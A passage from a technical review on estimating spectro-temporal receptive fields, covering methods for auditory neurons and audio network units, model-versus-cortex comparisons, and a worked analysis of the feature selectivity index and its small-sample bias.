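However, because the simulated primary cortex is linear, each of these models is equivalent to an ordinary STRF acting on the cochleagram. The models' advantage must therefore come from limiting the filters that the fit can choose, much as regularisation does, and not from a new kind of computation. The result makes it more plausible that secondary neurons sum a few primary-like patterns, but it does not identify the actual connections.

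Studies of other senses still use white noise to look for nonlinear responses. *Spike Generation in Electroreceptor Afferents Introduces Additional Spectral Response Components* (2026) recorded two types of neuron that carry signals from the electric sense and tested whether two frequencies in the stimulus interact to produce a response at their sum, which cannot happen in a linear neuron. Traces of this interaction appeared in most neurons of one type, but only in the minority of the other type that had little internal noise. Simulations with far more data suggested that these traces reflected the interaction that theory predicts. A noisy neuron can therefore look more linear than a less noisy one in a recording of ordinary length.

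## Estimating receptive fields for the units of a learned model

Most units, unlike neurons, have no noise, so an STRF's score on new sounds doesn't need the kind of correction Sahani and Linden devised. The activation is also a continuous number, which carries more information at each moment than the presence or absence of a spike. The researcher can test a practically unlimited number of sounds, and can also read the model's weights or compute how a small change in any input value would change the activation.

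The lack of noise makes stimulus correlations easier to handle. A linear unit with 680 weights and a resting level has 681 unknowns, so any 681 segments of sound that give independent equations determine it exactly, even if neighbouring channels nearly always rise and fall together. For such a unit, regularisation would only bring back false tuning. Few units are linear, however. In a short test, the part of a nonlinear unit's activation that no linear filter can capture acts like noise, and a longer test reduces its effect.

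Researchers have five main ways to estimate a unit's receptive field. They can give quite different pictures of the same unit.

### Reading the weights

In the first model layer, a unit's weights apply directly to the cochleagram. These weights, laid out by frequency and delay, are the unit's STRF. Reading them takes no extra computation and involves no estimation error.

In later layers, the weights apply to the activations of other units. Multiplying them by the weights of the earlier layers correctly relates them to the cochleagram only if there are no nonlinearities in between. Time constants, which govern how long units retain their input, can also be misleading if considered alone. In *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, every model layer has the same set of time constants, yet units in later layers came to respond to longer stretches of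 input.

In a sparse coding model, even the first model layer needs care, because a unit's weights describe the pattern it adds when the model rebuilds a sound, and not the filter that determines its activation. Suppose a model has two channels and two units with the patterns $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. If we ignore the sparseness penalty, the activations that rebuild a sound $(x_1,x_2)$ exactly are

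$$a_1=x_1-0.75\,x_2,\qquad a_2=1.25\,x_2.$$

The first unit's pattern is $(1,0)$, but its filter is $(1,-0.75)$, so energy in channel 2 lowers its activation. This happens because the second unit accounts for some of the energy in channel 1 whenever channel 2 is loud. A physiologist who recorded from the first unit would find inhibition that its pattern does not show.

Some designers build a network so that its filters are easy to read. Riad, Karadayi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning spectro-temporal representations of complex sounds with parameterized neural networks*, restricted each filter in an early model layer to a Gabor function, a wave under a bell-shaped envelope:

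$$g(t,f)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_t\sigma_f}\,e^{-\frac12\left(\frac{t^2}{\sigma_t^2}+\frac{f^2}{\sigma_f^2}\right)}\,e^{2\pi i F(t\cos\gamma+f\sin\gamma)}.$$

The envelope's duration is $\sigma_t$ and its width in frequency is $\sigma_f$. The wave has frequency $F$ and direction $\gamma$, so the filter's modulation rate is $F\cos\gamma$ in time and $F\sin\gamma$ across frequency. Each filter covers 9 frequency channels and 111 time steps, about 1.1 seconds. Training adjusts these four parameters per filter instead of 999 weights, and the modulation rates can be calculated directly from $F$ and $\gamma$.

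The restriction helps with some tasks and hurts with others. The network detected speech in recordings of meetings with an error rate of 5.8%, against 7.9% for a version whose filters started as Gabor functions but could then take any shape. It did worse at verifying who was speaking, with an error rate of 6.4% against 3.9% for a model that learns band-pass filters on the raw waveform. Both of these rates were measured at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Riad and colleagues suspect that their filters make it harder for the network to learn the harmonic structure of voices.

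They also report that the filters learned for speech resemble the tuning of the human superior temporal gyrus, a region of auditory cortex on the side of the brain. In the recordings they cite, tuning averaged 0.4 cycles per octave and 16 cycles per second, with standard deviations of 0.55 and 11. These spreads are so wide that many sets of filters would match the recordings. Some features of the filters come from the formula and not from training. For instance, King and colleagues report that cortical neurons favour the recent past, but no filter can do so because the formula makes the envelope symmetrical in time.

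### Probing with noise or ripples

A modeller can also estimate a unit's receptive field as a physiologist would a neuron's, by presenting noise or ripples and applying reverse correlation. This works for a unit in any layer and requires only computing time, not knowledge of the network's design. With 384,000 independent segments of white noise, the estimate for a linear unit with 680 weights has a correlation above 0.99 with the true filter.

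The main source of error is that noise is unlike anything in the training data. A unit deep in a network trained on speech may barely respond to noise, like many cortical neurons. If the unit has a threshold and its output stays at zero throughout, the average is zero too. Even if it responds, its filter for noise may differ from its filter for speech, as neurons' STRFs differ between synthetic and natural sounds.

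The modeller also has to choose whether to generate the noise as a waveform or directly as a cochleagram. A network that takes a cochleagram as input can be given one in which every value is independent, which is ideal for reverse correlation. But usually no real sound has such a cochleagram, because neighbouring cochlear filters overlap and pick up some of the same energy, so it could not be matched by a sound played to an animal. To compare the unit with a neuron, the modeller should therefore generate the noise as a waveform, pass it through the cochlear filters, and correct for the correlations that the filters introduce.

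### Averaging the sounds that activate a unit most

Many modellers estimate a unit's receptive field from the training sounds. They run a large collection through the network, keep the excerpts that activate the unit most, and average them. This takes one pass through the collection and always finds sounds that the unit responds to, if the collection contains any.

Averaging only the top segments also wastes most of the data. Suppose our linear unit with 680 weights receives the same 384,000 segments of white noise, and we keep the 25 that produce the largest responses. These lie about 4 standard deviations from the mean along the unit's filter. In the other 679 directions they vary at random, and averaging 25 segments reduces that scatter only fivefold. The remaining scatter, combined across those directions, is about 5 standard deviations. The average therefore has a correlation of only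 about 0.6 with the true filter.

Natural sounds also introduce stimulus correlations. Młynarski and McDermott demonstrate their effect in an appendix, using a model in which they know the right answer. Each unit in the first model layer has a learned kernel, the pattern of frequency and time that it adds to the reconstructed cochleagram. They averaged the natural sounds that most strongly activated one of these units, and the average looked very different from the unit's kernel. For a unit in the second layer, the average also looked very different from an estimate made without averaging stimuli. Because they show only one unit from each layer, we know that the error can be large but not how large it typically is.

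The reason is that every excerpt contains other patterns besides the unit's own. If $\phi_j$ is the pattern of unit $j$ and $\bar a_j$ is its mean activation in the chosen excerpts, the average for unit 1 is roughly

$$\bar a_1\phi_1+\sum_{j\neq1}\bar a_j\phi_j.$$

Activations in this model layer cannot be negative, so the other terms add up instead of cancelling. Subtracting the average of all sounds removes patterns that are equally common everywhere, but leaves those that tend to occur with the unit's own pattern, such as the other harmonics of a voice when the unit's pattern is a single harmonic.

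Correcting the average with the covariance matrix would not recover the kernel either. Suppose the activations in the two-unit example above vary independently, and we weight each sound by the first unit's activation. The uncorrected average gives $(1,0)$, the pattern that the unit contributes to the model's description of a sound. The corrected average gives $(1,-0.75)$, the filter that describes what drives the unit. A neuron's corrected STRF also estimates a filter, so the filter is a better counterpart to it than the pattern.

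The average can also hide what the excerpts have in common. One of Młynarski and McDermott's units responded positively to vowels spoken by men and, in most cases, negatively to vowels spoken by women. A listener could hear the difference, but the two sets of excerpts overlapped heavily when plotted by frequency and time or by modulation rate.

### Generating sounds from a single unit

A generative model can produce sounds as well as analyse them, so a researcher can estimate receptive fields without averaging stimuli. Młynarski and McDermott used this method for the second layer of their model, whose units set how strongly the first-layer kernels are likely to be active. They switched on one second-layer unit, set all the others to zero, and drew random kernel activations from the resulting distribution. They then summed the kernels, weighted by these activations, to make a cochleagram,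 repeated the process, and averaged the cochleagrams.

Because the sounds come from one unit alone, patterns that accompany it in nature cannot affect the average. The method takes little computation. The random draws are not strictly necessary, because the mean of each kernel's distribution is known and one can add up the kernels in proportion to these means.

The estimated receptive field depends on how strongly the researcher activates the unit. Each weight in the model's second layer acts through an exponential, so at an activation of 1, a weight of 0.7 doubles a kernel's expected strength and a weight of $-0.7$ halves it. At an activation of 2, the same weights multiply and divide the strength by four. If two kernels with these weights start out equal, the first becomes four times as strong as the second at an activation of 1 and sixteen times as strong at an activation of 2, so the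 receptive field changes in shape as well as size.

A more basic limitation is that the method finds the sound a unit stands for in the model, which may not be the sound that activates it most. When the model analyses a real sound, a unit can stay inactive because another unit fits the sound better. Physiologists have no equivalent method, because they cannot switch on one cortical neuron and record the sound it stands for.

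### The gradient as a local filter

The remaining method computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the input, which measures how the activation would change if the input changed slightly. The gradient has one value for every frequency and delay, so it can be drawn as an STRF. Unlike an ordinary STRF, it can be different for every sound.

For example, a small network with two input channels might have hidden units that compute $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ and $\max(0,x_2-x_1)$. Its output adds the two, so it responds to any difference between the channels. When channel 1 is louder, only the first hidden unit is active and the gradient is $(1,-1)$; when channel 2 is louder, the gradient is $(-1,1)$. If the two cases are equally common and mirror each other, reverse correlation finds no tuning, but the gradients show both filters the network uses.

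In networks like this one, whose units are either silent or linear and have no added constants, multiplying the gradient by the input gives exactly the activation. One can find the gradient by deleting the silent units and multiplying the remaining weights, although software computes it automatically.

The gradient is also related to reverse correlation. If the stimuli $\mathbf{s}$ are Gaussian with a mean of zero and covariance $C$, and $a$ is the activation, then

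$$\langle\mathbf{s}\,a\rangle=C\left\langle\frac{\partial a}{\partial\mathbf{s}}\right\rangle.$$

So the corrected average from a noise experiment is the mean of all the local filters, which extends the previous section's result for a single filter. An ordinary STRF therefore leaves out how the local filters vary around their mean.

Local filters can mislead in other ways. The gradient is zero for a silent unit, even if a slightly larger change in the sound would make it respond, and for a unit at its maximum, even though the sound is driving it strongly. In networks that multiply signals, the dot product of the gradient and the input no longer equals the activation. If $a=x_1x_2$, the gradient is $(x_2,x_1)$, and its dot product with the input is $2x_1x_2$, twice the activation.

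### Dynamic STRFs in the human auditory cortex

Researchers can also use local filters to study neurons if they first train a network to predict the neurons' responses. *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses* (Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues, 2020) did this with recordings from five patients who had electrodes in their brains for epilepsy treatment. The patients listened to 30 minutes of stories. The response was the strength of the electrical signal between 70 and 150 Hz, which rises and falls with the firing of neurons near the electrode, so each recording site reflects many neurons. Of the 97 sites that responded to speech, 50 were in Heschl's gyrus, which includes the primary auditory cortex, and 47 were in the superior temporal gyrus, which is mostly non-primary.

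For each site, Keshishian and colleagues fitted an ordinary linear STRF and a separate deep network, both of which received the most recent 400 milliseconds of a 32-channel spectrogram. They tested the two on eight new sentences, which the patients had heard six times so that the score could allow for noise. The network predicted the response better at 87 of the 97 sites. The share of predictable variance it explained was higher by an average of 0.07 in Heschl's gyrus and 0.13 in the superior temporal gyrus. It also did better than a linear-nonlinear model and a model of short-term adaptation.

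Keshishian and colleagues call the network's gradient at each moment the dynamic STRF. To find its reliable parts, they trained 20 networks per site, each without a different twentieth of the data, and kept only the dynamic STRF weights that had the same sign in at least 19 networks. Averaged over time, the dynamic STRF closely resembled the site's ordinary STRF, though less so at more nonlinear sites.

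They saw the filters change in three ways:

- **Gain change.** The filter keeps its shape but grows or shrinks, which may reflect adaptation to recent sound. The two regions did not differ significantly in this respect.
- **Temporal hold.** The filter keeps its shape but slides further into the past from one moment to the next, so it stays aligned with a sound that has already ended. This allows a brief click to produce a long response without any loss of precision about when the click occurred. A linear filter can prolong the response only by blurring the click. The hold lasted about 100 milliseconds on average in Heschl's gyrus and 160 in the superior temporal gyrus.
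- **Shape change.** The filter switches to a different pattern of frequencies and delays. This was also more pronounced in the superior temporal gyrus.

Together, measures of these three changes predicted how much the network improved on the linear STRF at each site, with a correlation of 0.76. Their separate contributions are less certain, because sites with more of one kind of change often had more of another. When Keshishian and colleagues grouped each site's filters by shape, about 85% of sites had only one main group, so most sites did not alternate between clearly distinct filters. At the sites that did, different neurons near the electrode could have been responding to different sounds, rather than one neuron changing its filter.

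The dynamic STRF is computed from a network fitted to cortical responses, so it describes the cortex only as well as that network predicts those responses. This limitation doesn't arise for a unit in a learned model, because the analysis is run directly on the network that produced the unit's activations. However, Keshishian and colleagues note that their method does not apply to recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back and earlier input can affect the response indefinitely.

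### Measuring how much sound a unit uses

Recent studies of speech networks often measure only how much of the surrounding sound affects a unit. Here too, gradients and more direct tests can give different impressions. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, compared two measures in HuBERT, a network that learns by filling in masked stretches of speech. First, they removed everything outside a window and measured how much the activations changed. The change became negligible only when the window was about 4 seconds long, or 2 seconds on each side. Second, they summed the squared gradients of all the units in a layer at each time shift and took the square root. This measure peaked sharply at the current moment and fell away within a few tenths of a second.

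The two results need not conflict. Hundreds of distant moments may each have a tiny effect that becomes noticeable only when all of them are removed together. The gradient measure was still useful for comparing layers. By this measure, the amount of context used by HuBERT's units grew from the first to the seventh of its 12 transformer layers, then stayed about the same. Meng and colleagues took the gradient at the output of the network's convolutional front end, so their figures exclude the context that the front end adds.

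A third technique presents the same segment of sound in two different surroundings. If the unit's two responses become identical at some point during the segment, everything that affects the unit at that point lies within the segment. The unit's integration window is the length of the shortest segment for which this happens. Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani, in *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration In Deep Speech Recognition Systems*, used this technique because it is unclear how a local gradient relates to the overall computation of a nonlinear network. They cut speech into segments of 20 milliseconds to 2.48 seconds and played them in two random orders to DeepSpeech2, a recurrent network that transcribes speech. They took the window to be the segment length at which the two responses reached a correlation of 0.75.

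The median window grew from 58 milliseconds in the first model layer to 592 in the last recurrent layer. In an untrained copy of the network, the medians of the five recurrent layers were all between 167 and 204 milliseconds. Training shortened the early windows and lengthened the late ones.

The technique needs only responses, so it works on neurons too. Sabat, Gouyette and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information*, found windows of roughly 15 to 150 milliseconds in the ferret's auditory cortex, with medians of 31 in the primary area and 54 outside it. The network's windows are several times longer, but the figures are not directly comparable. Sabat and colleagues defined the window differently, as the interval that contains 75% of a smooth curve fitted to the correlations, and their animals heard ferret calls and music as well as speech. Both studies show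 windows lengthening at later stages, and this trend is safer to compare than the durations themselves.

### The same stimuli and the same estimator

A researcher should show the neuron and the unit the same stimuli and estimate both receptive fields in the same way. Otherwise, a difference between the estimates may come from the method. Suppose a neuron and a unit both have the filter $(1,0)$ from the previous section's example of two correlated channels. A researcher who reads the unit's weights but takes an uncorrected average for the neuron will compare $(1,0)$ with $(1,0.8)$ and wrongly conclude that the filters differ.

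Norman-Haignere, Keshishian and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal integration in human auditory cortex is predominantly yoked to absolute time*, show what a common procedure can reveal. They asked whether integration windows have a fixed length or stretch to fit the phoneme or word being spoken. To find out, they slowed speech down and speeded it up by a factor of $\sqrt3$ each way, which made every phoneme three times as long in the slow version as in the fast one. If $w_{\text{slow}}$ and $w_{\text{fast}}$ are the windows for the two versions, the index

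$$\frac{\log w_{\text{slow}}-\log w_{\text{fast}}}{\log 3}$$

is 0 for a window of fixed length and 1 for a window that stretches fully with the speech.

The procedure was first checked on two simple models with known answers. The index was near 0 for an STRF model and near 1 for a model that adds up phonemes. In DeepSpeech2, the index rose from the early layers to the late ones, but only after training. In the human auditory cortex, the windows lengthened by only about 5% of the change in the speech, even in non-primary regions. STRFs would have hidden this difference between the network and the cortex, because an STRF has a fixed window by definition.

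Using the same stimuli is often the easier half of the rule. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) took a test that neuroscientists use to find speech regions in the brain and applied it to the units of an audio network. The test compares spoken non-words with quilted speech, which keeps the simple acoustic features of speech but scrambles the rest. A group of 340 units responded less to quilted speech than to the other conditions, as the human superior temporal gyrus does. The difference was only about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it was highly significant in a statistical test across units. Units have no noise of their own and often share much of their input, so significance across units is weak evidence that an effect is large or would appear in another network.

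A fair comparison can still give a false match. Suppose the neuron responds only to channel 1 and the unit only to channel 2. Tested with the same speech and without correction, they yield averages of $(1,0.8)$ and $(0.8,1)$. The normalised inner product of these averages, which is 0 for unrelated patterns and 1 for patterns of the same shape, is 0.98. Running the whole procedure on simulated cells with known, different filters, using the same sounds, shows how similar the estimates can be when the filters differ. Giving the simulated cells and the real units as much noise and as little recording time as the neurons had also prevents a difference in data quality from being mistaken for a difference in tuning.

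## The feature selectivity index

Two neurons can have the same STRF even though one fires only for sounds that closely match it and the other fires for many sounds that each contain a small part of its pattern. *The Contribution of Spike Threshold to Acoustic Feature Selectivity, Spike Information Content* (Escabí, Nassiri and colleagues, 2005) describes both kinds of neuron, recorded in the inferior colliculus of anaesthetised cats. During about 20 minutes of ripples, one neuron fired only 139 times, mostly after sounds that resembled its STRF. Another fired 22,355 times, after sounds so varied that few resembled its STRF. The feature selectivity index (FSI) quantifies this difference.

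### From spikes to an index

The index starts with the stretch of sound before a single spike. Miller, Escabí and Schreiner, in *Feature Selectivity and Interneuronal Cooperation in the Thalamocortical System* (2001), treat this segment and the STRF as vectors and compute their similarity index,

$$\mathrm{SI}_n=\frac{\langle \mathbf{k},\mathbf{s}_n\rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{k}\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{s}_n\rVert},$$

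where $\mathbf{k}$ is the STRF and $\mathbf{s}_n$ the segment before the $n$-th spike. For an STRF of $(2,-1)$, the segment $(1,-1)$ has a similarity of 0.95, the segment $(1,1)$ has 0.32 and the segment $(1,2)$ has 0. Doubling every value in a segment changes nothing, because the index compares only shapes. That suits ripples, which have a fixed contrast. In speech, where contrast varies a good deal, a faint trace of the pattern would count as much as a strong one.

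The full procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate the STRF as the average of the segments before the neuron's spikes, and find its statistically significant points.
2. Compute the similarity index between the STRF and the segment before each of those same spikes.
3. Form the cumulative distribution $P(x)$, the share of spikes with a similarity of $x$ or less, and compute the area $A_{\text{actual}}$ under it from $-1$ to $1$.
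4. Place 12,000 spikes at random times in the sound, compare the segments before them with the neuron's STRF, and compute the area $A_{\text{random}}$ in the same way.
5. Calculate

$$\mathrm{FSI}=\frac{A_{\text{random}}-A_{\text{actual}}}{A_{\text{random}}}.$$

A neuron that fires only after exact copies of its STRF has a similarity of 1 for every spike. Its cumulative distribution stays at zero until similarity reaches 1, so the area is 0 and the FSI is 1. A neuron that fires at random has the same area as the random spikes, so its FSI is 0. The random spikes serve as a baseline because some STRFs resemble the ripple slightly more often than others, regardless of when the neuron fires.

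### What the areas measure

The areas make the index look more complicated than it is. The following derivation, like the other worked calculations below, is not taken from the papers on the index. A spike with similarity $x$ adds nothing to the cumulative distribution below $x$ and a constant amount from $x$ up to $1$. Its contribution to the area is therefore $1-x$, divided by the number of spikes. Adding up the contributions gives

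$$A_{\text{actual}}=\int_{-1}^{1}P(x)\,dx=1-m,$$

where $m$ is the mean similarity. If $m_{\text{r}}$ is the mean for the random spikes, then

$$\mathrm{FSI}=\frac{(1-m_{\text{r}})-(1-m)}{1-m_{\text{r}}}=\frac{m-m_{\text{r}}}{1-m_{\text{r}}}.$$

Means of 0.30 and 0.02, for example, give areas of 0.70 and 0.98 and an FSI of $0.28/0.98$, or 0.29. The FSI is the mean similarity corrected for chance. With ripples the chance level is close to zero, so the FSI nearly equals the mean similarity. Escabí and colleagues report mean similarities of 0.53 and 0.06 for their two example neurons. The individual values ranged from $-0.02$ to $1.0$ for the first and from $-0.56$ to $0.60$ for the second, but this spread does not affect the FSI.

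The mean similarity also has a simple geometric meaning. Scale every segment to a length of 1, and let $\mathbf{a}$ be the average of the scaled segments. If $\mathbf{a}$ serves as the STRF, then

$$m=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\langle\mathbf{a},\mathbf{s}_n\rangle}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert}=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert}=\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert .$$

Identical segments have an average of length 1, and the more the segments differ, the more they cancel and the shorter the average becomes. So the FSI measures how much the sounds before the spikes resemble one another. (The equation is only approximate when the segments differ in length, or when the researcher keeps only part of the STRF or corrects it for stimulus correlations.)

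For neurons that respond to both ears, Escabí and colleagues used a modified index. They played an independent ripple to each ear, computed a similarity for each, and replaced the area with the volume under the joint cumulative distribution. As before, this volume is the mean of $(1-\mathrm{SI}_{\text{c}})(1-\mathrm{SI}_{\text{i}})$, where c is the ear on the opposite side of the head from the neuron and i is the ear on the same side. If both similarities average 0.30 and vary independently, the volume is $0.7\times0.7=0.49$ and the FSI is about 0.51, although either ear alone would give 0.30. Escabí and colleagues checked that the modified index agrees with the original for neurons driven by one ear, as it should, because the other ear's similarity averages zero. This agreement does not make FSI values comparable between neurons driven by one ear and neurons driven by both.

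### Values in the midbrain, thalamus and cortex

In the cat's inferior colliculus, Escabí and colleagues found FSIs from 0.08 to 0.71 in 61 neurons. About 80% were below 0.36, and the rest formed a separate, more selective cluster. More selective neurons fired less. The FSI was roughly proportional to the firing rate raised to the power $-0.35$, so a neuron that fired ten times as fast as another tended to have less than half the other's FSI.

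To explain this, Escabí and colleagues simulated neurons that each filter the ripple with an STRF and fire when their membrane voltage crosses a threshold. A neuron with a high threshold fires only in response to sounds that match its STRF well, so it has a lower firing rate and a higher FSI. The researchers chose the range of thresholds and noise levels to reproduce a different relation, between firing rate and the information carried by each spike. The simulated neurons still reproduced the recorded relation between firing rate and FSI, as well as the two clusters of FSIs. Because the thresholds were spread evenly over their range, two clusters need not mean two types of neuron.

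"Threshold" here means the distance from the resting voltage to the firing voltage, measured in standard deviations of the voltage that the sound produces. A weaker input has the same effect as a higher firing voltage, so the simulation does not identify a single biological mechanism.

Miller and colleagues used the index to study which spikes the thalamus passes on to the cortex. They recorded from both at once in anaesthetised cats, and in 29 of 741 pairs of neurons the timing of the spikes suggested that the thalamic neuron was driving the cortical one. Thalamic spikes that came 1 to 10 milliseconds before a cortical spike, and so may have triggered it, had a mean FSI of 0.37, compared with 0.28 for all thalamic spikes. The two values should be equal if the cortical neuron passed on thalamic spikes regardless of the sound, so Miller and colleagues concluded that other inputs help determine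 which spikes get through.

Coincidental spikes may explain part of the difference. Connected neurons have overlapping STRFs, so a sound that matches one neuron's STRF well often drives both neurons. A thalamic spike that merely coincides with a cortical one is therefore more likely than the average thalamic spike to follow a good match, which raises the FSI even if the thalamic spike triggered nothing. Miller and colleagues corrected for such coincidences when they estimated the STRF of the triggering spikes, but the figure of 0.37 includes all spikes in the time window.

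They also report that selectivity was 65% higher on average for these spikes. This figure is the average of each neuron's percentage change, which gives more weight to neurons with a low FSI, so it is larger than the 32% rise from 0.28 to 0.37.

In the cat's primary auditory cortex, Atencio and Schreiner found a median FSI of 0.09 for 393 narrowly tuned neurons and 0.06 for 123 broadly tuned ones. Across all the neurons, the correlation between FSI and sharpness of tuning was only 0.20, so sharpness accounts for about 4% of the variation in FSI.

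The thalamic and cortical studies may not have computed the same quantity, so their FSIs may not show that cortical neurons are about a third as selective as thalamic ones. Escabí and colleagues compare the STRF with the sound only at the STRF's significant points, while Atencio and Schreiner describe a sum over all the rows and columns of the STRF. If the significant points fill a tenth of the grid, sound energy elsewhere adds nothing to the inner product but makes the segment about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times as long. A similarity of 0.28 would then become 0.09 with no change in the neuron. The studies also used different ripples, with modulation rates of up to 100 cycles per second in the thalamic study and 40 in the cortical one. It is therefore safest to compare FSIs from the same study.

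### Different cells with the same score

Because the FSI depends only on a mean, quite different cells can have the same one. Take a unit that responds perfectly to any of $k$ features, where the features are patterns of equal length at right angles to one another. If each feature accounts for an equal share of the responses, the average segment is

$$\mathbf{a}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{f}_j,\qquad \lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}.$$

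With a chance level of zero, the FSI is therefore $1/\sqrt{k}$. A unit that responds to exactly four patterns and nothing else scores 0.5.

A unit with a single feature can score the same if it is noisy. Suppose half of its responses follow the exact feature and the other half occur at random. The random segments average out, so the STRF has the shape of the feature. The similarities are then 1 for half the responses and about 0 for the rest, and their mean is again 0.5. In general, a cell with $k$ features that drive a fraction $p$ of its responses has an FSI of $p/\sqrt k$, so a score of 0.25 could come from 16 features without noise or from 4 features with half the responses at random.

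The researcher can separate these cases using the distribution of similarities, which has already been computed. For the four-feature unit every similarity is 0.5, whereas the noisy unit's distribution has one peak at 0 and another at 1. Real distributions are less tidy, because natural segments and ripples contain energy besides the feature.

Cells that respond to both a pattern and its negative are a bigger problem for the index. The negative has energy exactly where the pattern lacks it. If three quarters of a unit's responses follow the pattern and one quarter follow the negative, the average is half the pattern. The similarities are 1 and $-1$ in the same proportions, so the FSI is again 0.5. If the two are equally common, the average is zero, and so is the denominator of the similarity index. In a finite recording, chance leaves a small nonzero average, and the unit gets an FSI near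 0 even though it responds only to one pattern and its negative.

Such neurons exist. Homma, See and colleagues (2024), in *Receptive-field nonlinearities in primary auditory cortex*, estimated the filters of cortical neurons with the method of maximally informative dimensions, which can find a filter even when the average is zero. They then computed an asymmetry index for the curve that relates filter output to firing rate,

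$$\mathrm{ASI}=\frac{R-L}{R+L},$$

where $R$ is the sum of the curve's values for positive outputs and $L$ the sum for negative ones. A neuron that ignores the sign of the pattern has an index of 0. Symmetric curves of this kind were more common in awake squirrel monkeys and mice than in anaesthetised monkeys, cats and rats. The comparison within squirrel monkeys is the most telling, because there the difference cannot come from the species. All the FSIs reported above come from anaesthetised cats, so recordings from awake animals may contain more neurons for which the index fails. A researcher can compute the asymmetry index first and set those neurons aside.

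The FSI also depends on the size of the receptive field. Suppose a unit responds equally to all sounds that push its filter's output above two standard deviations. If it is tested with white noise, the outputs that make it respond average about 2.4 standard deviations. A segment with $D$ independent points has a length of about $\sqrt D$ standard deviations, so the FSI is roughly $2.4/\sqrt D$. The FSI is 0.32 for a receptive field with 50 points and 0.17 for one with 200, although both units respond to 2.3% of segments. Lowering the 50-point unit's threshold to one standard deviation would also reduce its FSI, to 0.21.

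If the receptive fields of the broadly tuned cortical neurons above had 2.25 times as many independent points, that alone would reduce an FSI from 0.09 to 0.06. These neurons also had a higher median firing rate, 7.4 spikes per second against 3.3, which suggests a lower threshold. The FSI cannot distinguish the effect of more independent points from that of a lower threshold.

### Units that do not spike

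Because their units have no spikes to mark particular segments, Młynarski and McDermott treated the 25 cochleagram excerpts that activated a unit most as if each had caused one spike. They averaged these excerpts and correlated each one with the average. They then did the same for randomly chosen excerpts and computed the FSI from the two areas.

Units in the second layer of their model have negative as well as positive activations. For these units, they computed one index from the 25 most positive responses and another from the 25 most negative, then averaged the two. This prevents a pattern and its negative from cancelling when the unit gives them activations of opposite sign, but the patterns can still cancel when the unit gives both the same positive activation.

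Choosing only the strongest responses makes a unit look more selective than a neuron with the same filter. When the linear unit with 680 weights from the previous section is tested with white noise, its 25 best segments out of 384,000 lie about 4 standard deviations out along the filter. A typical segment has a length of about 26 in the same units, so the similarity of these segments to the filter is about 0.15. Suppose a neuron has the same filter, and its firing rate rises by a third of its mean for each standard deviation of the filter's output. The segments before its spikes lie only a third of a standard deviation out, on average, and their similarity to the filter is about 0.013. The two values differ by a factor of twelve even though the filter is the same, because taking the top 25 segments acts like a very high threshold.

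A fairer method treats the activation as a firing rate and samples excerpts with probability proportional to the activation they produce. Weak responses then count as they do for a neuron. If activations can be negative, positive and negative values must be treated separately.

Correlations in natural sounds also affect the FSI. Suppose there are two channels, each always at $1$ or $-1$ relative to its mean, and a unit responds whenever channel 1 is above its mean. If the channels vary independently, the unit responds to $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ equally often. The average is $(1,0)$, each segment has a similarity of 0.71 to it, and the FSI is 0.71. If the channels always move together, the same unit responds only to $(1,1)$ and its FSI is 1. A high FSI on speech may therefore mean only that the sounds containing a unit's feature are very similar, as the vowels of male speakers are.

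Młynarski and McDermott wanted the index to measure abstraction. They reason that a unit that is invariant to some change in the sound should have an FSI below 1, which is correct if the excerpts include such changes. But an FSI below 1 does not imply that a unit is abstract. In the example with independent channels, the unit scores 0.71 because it ignores channel 2. That could count as invariance, but the unit is also a simple detector of energy in one channel. Noise can also lower a neuron's FSI, though not that of a noiseless unit.

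### The bias from using few excerpts

With only 25 excerpts, the FSI is too high even when the excerpts have nothing in common. Each excerpt makes up one twenty-fifth of the average with which it is compared, so it always resembles that average a little. Let $n$ unrelated excerpts have a length of 1. The squared length of their average is

$$\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_i\lVert\mathbf{s}_i\rVert^2+\sum_{i\neq j}\langle\mathbf{s}_i,\mathbf{s}_j\rangle\Big)\approx\frac{1}{n^2}\,(n+0)=\frac1n .$$

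The mean similarity equals the length of the average, so it is about $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.2 for 25 excerpts and 0.009 for 12,000. The random excerpts in the procedure do not reveal the problem because they were not included in the average. Their mean similarity is about zero, so the whole 0.2 remains in the FSI.

If the excerpts do share something, and their mean similarity would be $m$ in an unlimited sample, then the value from $n$ excerpts is about

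$$m_n\approx\sqrt{m^2+\frac{1-m^2}{n}}.$$

The bias matters most for unselective cells. With 25 excerpts, a true value of 0.50 becomes 0.53 and one of 0.30 becomes 0.36. The cortical medians of 0.06 and 0.09 would become 0.21 and 0.22, nearly erasing the difference between them. If two model layers are both tested with 25 excerpts, the same bias affects both, so it narrows a real difference between them but does not create one. Comparing model units with neurons is riskier, because a unit with no selectivity would seem more than twice as selective as a typical cortical neuron.

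This bias has little effect on most of the neural values. It would lower the value by less than 0.01 even for the neuron with 139 spikes and a mean similarity of 0.53. At their median rate, Atencio and Schreiner's narrowly tuned neurons fired about 3,000 times in 15 minutes, which puts the bias at about 0.002.

The spikes that Miller and colleagues singled out were fewer. At the mean firing rates they report, a pair would yield roughly 800 of them in 20 minutes, enough to keep the bias near 0.002 for an FSI of 0.28. For a quieter pair with 150 such spikes, however, the small sample alone would raise a true FSI of 0.10 by 30%, to 0.13, if the STRF was estimated from those same spikes. The average rise of 65% is therefore more susceptible to this bias than the rise from 0.28 to 0.37.

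The formula $1/\sqrt n$ rests on three assumptions, and natural sounds can break all of them:

- **The excerpts are independent.** If the 25 strongest excerpts come from five moments in the recordings, with five almost identical excerpts around each, they act like five excerpts and the bias is about 0.45. A minimum gap between excerpts prevents this.
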